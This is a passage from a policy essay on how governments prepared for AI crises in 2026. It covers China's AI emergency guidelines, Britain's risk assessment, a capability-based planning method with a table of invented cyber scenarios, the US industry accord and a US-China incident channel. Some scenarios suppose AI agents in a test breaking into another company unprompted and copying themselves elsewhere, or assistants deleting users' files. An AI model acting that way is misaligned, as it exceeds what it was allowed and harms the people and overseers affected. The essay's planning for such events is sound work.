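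China's written plans go further. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. A national standards committee then issued emergency guidelines for companies that offer generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. The guidelines follow the four phases of China's general emergency system: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction.

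This gives officials a shared vocabulary and a procedure they already use for floods and epidemics. But Zhang and colleagues point out that China's existing rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to require tests for catastrophic dangers and to make developers adopt frontier safety policies. They also suggest regular tabletop exercises based on past incidents and near misses, so that the lessons aren't lost when the people who learned them leave.

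Britain's difficulty is how its government chooses which risks to plan for. Its National Security Risk Assessment ranks dangers by likelihood and impact. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) says the assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and any it considers less likely than once in 100,000 years. The paper's sources for this date from 2018 and 2021, so the method may have changed since.

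A two-year limit works badly for anything that takes longer than two years to prepare for. If an AI danger will arrive in four years and the equipment to deal with it takes three years to build, work has to start within a year, but the danger won't enter the assessment until a year after that. Britain's risk register also treats AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up over time, rather than a possible sudden emergency. In June 2026 the government published *AI Scenarios 2030*, which describes five possible worlds, but Mengesha and colleagues object that it doesn't work out what the state would have to be able to do in them.

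### Planning by capability

Their alternative is to ask which abilities a government would need in many different emergencies, rather than which emergency is most likely. Armed forces have planned this way for decades. Here "capability" means something a government can do, such as cutting off a model, not something an AI model can do.

The planner starts with a set of scenarios. Mengesha and colleagues use four classes of threat: loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. For each class they choose three yes-or-no questions. For cyberattacks, the questions are whether somebody intends the harm, whether few people or many have access to the AI, and whether the AI acts on its own or a human approves each step. The answers can combine in eight ways, and the planner finds a scenario for each. Four classes would give 32 scenarios, though the pilot version has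 slightly fewer.

The axes are meant to stop planners from collecting variations on whatever worries them most. After the 11 September 2001 attacks, the US government drew up 15 national planning scenarios, and 12 of them involved terrorism. The list of capabilities that officials derived from those scenarios also emphasized terrorism.

Next comes a list of government capabilities, each made up of an action and its target. "Contain" and "deployment" combine to mean cutting off a model that people are already using. The planner then rates each capability in each scenario on five points:

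1. Does the scenario create a need for it?
2. Could a competent government use it in time without having prepared?
3. Is it necessary, in the sense that nothing else could replace it?
4. How well does it work, from 1 (no noticeable difference) to 3 (changes the course of the crisis)?
5. How bad are its side effects, from 1 (money and effort only) to 3 (lasting harm, or harm to people who were in little danger)?

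The table works through one capability, cutting off a model in use, across eight cyber scenarios. The scenarios and ratings are invented.

| Scenario | Needed | Usable unprepared | Necessary | Effect | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gang uses a company's model and approves each break-in | Yes | Yes | No | 3 | 1 |
| A spy agency sets a company's agents loose on banks | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 2 |
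| Many gangs run downloaded models and approve each break-in | Yes | No | No | 1 | 2 |
| Downloaded agents attack waterworks on their owners' orders | Yes | No | No | 1 | 2 |
| An engineer approves a test that hits a real company by mistake | Yes | Yes | No | 2 | 1 |
| Agents in a test break into another company unprompted | Yes | No | Yes | 3 | 1 |
| Thousands of firms approve the same faulty AI-written repair | No | – | – | – | – |
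| Popular AI assistants start deleting their users' files | Yes | No | Yes | 2 | 3 |

The sixth scenario resembles the Hugging Face break-in. The planner has to decide when the government acts, because every rating depends on it. Under the method, this is the earliest moment when the need exists, a well-meaning government would know about it, and the action could still reach its target. Planners must also assume that the capabilities that should come earlier, such as detection, are missing. In this scenario, the government therefore learns of the attack only when the victim reports it, 12 hours after it began.

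Cutting off the model at that point would stop the attack, so it scores 3 for effect. Nothing else would stop the attack, so the capability is necessary. It would only interrupt a test, so it scores 1 for side effects. The planner judges whether the government could manage this without preparation by asking how long it could wait before things got worse. If the agents would copy themselves elsewhere after 24 hours, officials have 12 hours to find out whose agents they are and make the company stop them, and a government that had never practised this would probably fail.

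A government can apply different rules to the same ratings. A "no-regret" rule counts the scenarios in which a capability works at least moderately well without severe side effects. Cutting off the model passes in four of the eight scenarios, though in two of those it needs preparation. A stricter rule counts only the scenarios in which a capability changes the course of the crisis, again without severe side effects. Cutting off the model passes that rule in three. It fails both rules in the last scenario because hospitals and other users who depend on the assistants would lose them without warning.

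In the pilot, the research team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and assigned the ratings themselves instead of asking a panel of experts. They describe the resulting ranking as tentative. Coordination, which meant getting institutions to act and acting jointly with other countries, came first under nearly every ranking rule. All but one of the 13 capabilities generally needed preparation. Some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 at once. A government with an independent 90 per cent chance of having each of those 12 would have only about a 28 per cent chance of having them all.

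Coordination may rank high because of the scoring. The no-regret rule requires only that a capability help a little, and coordination would probably do that in almost any emergency. When Mengesha and colleagues counted only decisive capabilities, institutional mobilisation qualified in 4 per cent of scenarios, while cutting off a model in use qualified in 32 per cent. Governments may also prefer to work on coordination for the wrong reason, since they can show progress on it by writing documents.

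One of the recommendations that requires few resources is to name a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance, so that nobody has to decide during the emergency who is in charge.

The method has other limits that its designers acknowledge. It identifies the capabilities a government should have, but someone must still check whether a particular government has them. It also doesn't set triggers. It avoids estimating how likely each scenario is, but giving them all equal weight has much the same effect as assuming they are equally likely. If two of the eight cyber scenarios will almost never happen, a capability that helps only in those two looks as useful as one that helps in two common ones.

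### What governments did in 2026

Britain's response to Mythos Preview relied on staff and tests that the AI Security Institute already had. They allowed the institute to compare the new model with earlier ones, which helped the government recognise the danger, though the tests didn't settle what to do about it.

In June, Trump ordered a voluntary system for the US government to examine advanced models before their release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the order as an apparent reaction to the cybersecurity risks of such models, and it came about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Two years earlier, Wasil and colleagues had already described voluntary testing by the American and British safety institutes and warned that companies might not give the testers enough access. The order therefore fits Kingdon's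 account fairly well, though the drafters' own papers would be better evidence than the timing.

After the summer's incidents, the White House chose a lighter approach. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the preference for working with companies over regulating them. The companies promised internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee.

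The accord appears to have borrowed its content, but its timing looks improvised. It came 70 days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. Officials and companies then met on 3 December to set deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

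The arrangement closely resembles the one American law has imposed on listed companies' accounts since the Enron scandal, with internal controls, an outside auditor and an audit committee. Jay Clayton, whom Trump put in charge of carrying out the accord, once ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces those rules. Borrowing from finance saved time, but financial auditors check accounts against standards that took decades to develop, whereas the AI companies are due to hire their auditors a month before their own minimum standards are due.

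Wasil and colleagues had also wanted auditors, but they wanted the government to place them inside the companies. Under the accord, the companies choose the auditors and presumably pay them. The accord's four layers do not include a drill.

On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, led by Clayton, to coordinate federal policy and report within 120 days. At its first meeting, it adopted a charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk, including control of models (RedState, *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge*, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the charter also proposes examining whether to legally require AI companies to report security breaches and hacking incidents to the government.

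That question was at least two years old, and some American states had already answered part of it. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's, which takes effect in 2027, generally allows 72 hours. With a plan, the federal government could have proposed a version of these rules in August, but it instead set up a body to consider whether it wanted them.

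Outsiders were quicker to respond. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes proposals from Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, published within four days of the Force's announcement. They cover industry self-regulation, the security of downloadable models, and talks with China. Nguyen was acting as what Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur. The Force's report should show whether it adopts any of the proposals. The report is due in early February if the 120 days run from the announcement.

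The US-China channel for AI incidents was also announced before its details were settled. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) reports that American officials announced the plan before Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, and that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements don't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

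These details matter because of a problem in RAND's Robot Insurgency game, where players couldn't tell whether China or a rogue AI had attacked them. If an American company's agents got into a Chinese power grid by accident, Washington would have to persuade Beijing within hours that nobody had ordered the intrusion. An official in Beijing who has never heard of the caller has little reason to believe the explanation.

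The two countries' armed forces have a better model. They meet regularly to discuss safety at sea and have agreed rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) records that they held these meetings in May and November, and reviewed how both sides had followed the rules during the year. An AI channel could borrow that routine, including an occasional test call. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to draw up an action plan for a stable relationship, but it is unclear whether they gave the AI channel any staff or rules.

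China responded faster to a smaller scare at home. OpenClaw, a free AI agent that can act on a user's computer, spread through Chinese companies and local governments early in 2026. Zhang and colleagues report that regulators soon restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. The national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand an instruction and delete important emails or data, and an industry alliance advised organisations to monitor it and shut it down if it behaved abnormally.

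These steps resemble the monitoring and response phases of the emergency guidelines, but that doesn't prove anyone consulted the guidelines. The regulators were worried mainly about data security, which they had been policing for years, so experience could explain their speed just as well as the new plan could. China's government also owns the companies it was instructing, so it didn't need to negotiate an accord with them.

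### Prepared proposals and hasty laws

The argument for preparing proposals is that governments without them usually adopt a weak measure or none. New York's legislators passed a law with nearly the same text as California's, which shows that another state can reuse a finished draft. The emergency bill that officials had drafted after Exercise Cygnus was one of the few parts of Britain's pandemic planning that ministers could use at once. In 2026, the White House had no comparable text and ended up with a single page that six companies were willing to sign.

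A weak measure can also end the chance for stronger action, because politicians who believe that the accord has dealt with the problem may not return to it until the next disaster. A pandemic board that was behind with its work had reassured Britain's health secretary in this way. Representative Lori Trahan told CNN that the Super Intelligence Force lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and another Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, questioned whether it would produce real protections or only publicity. Both have political reasons to criticise Trump.

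The opposite danger is that a prepared proposal passes because it is ready, even though it doesn't suit the event. The USA PATRIOT Act became law 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It included surveillance powers that the Justice Department had sought before the attacks, and Congress had little time to examine them. The National Security Agency later relied on one section to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the section did not allow this.

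An AI incident could lead to laws of this kind. After an attack that used a downloaded model, a company that sells access to its own models might offer a ready-made bill against downloadable ones. The bill might be sensible, but the company would gain from it. A government could also draw the wrong lesson, for example by blaming a rival country for an accident and then speeding up its own AI programme.

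Whether a government should use a ready draft law depends on how well it fits the event and how long attention will last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a draft has a 60 per cent chance of fitting, and that it would prevent £100 million of harm if it fits and do £50 million of harm if it doesn't. Passing it is worth £40 million on average. A law written specially for the event would prevent £120 million of harm, but it would take a year, and once attention has moved on it would have only a 30 per cent chance of passing. It is therefore worth £36 million on average, so the government should use the draft. If the later law had a 50 per cent chance of passing, it would be worth £60 million, and waiting would be better.

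An expiry date strengthens the case for passing the draft. If the law lapses after six months unless the legislature renews it, a law that fits badly might do only £10 million of harm instead of £50 million. Assuming the legislature renews a law that fits, passing the draft is then worth £56 million on average, nearly as much as waiting is worth in the more favourable case. But the legislature might renew a bad law out of habit, as Congress repeatedly did with parts of the PATRIOT Act.

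Governments can also make their plans fit possible shocks better before one happens. Officials could test a draft emergency power over AI models against a set of scenarios like the eight above, including some its drafters did not have in mind. The test would show, for example, that a power to cut off a company's model does not work on downloaded models. The drafters could then narrow what the measure claims to cover or write a second one. This rehearsal would take little effort and would improve the draft.
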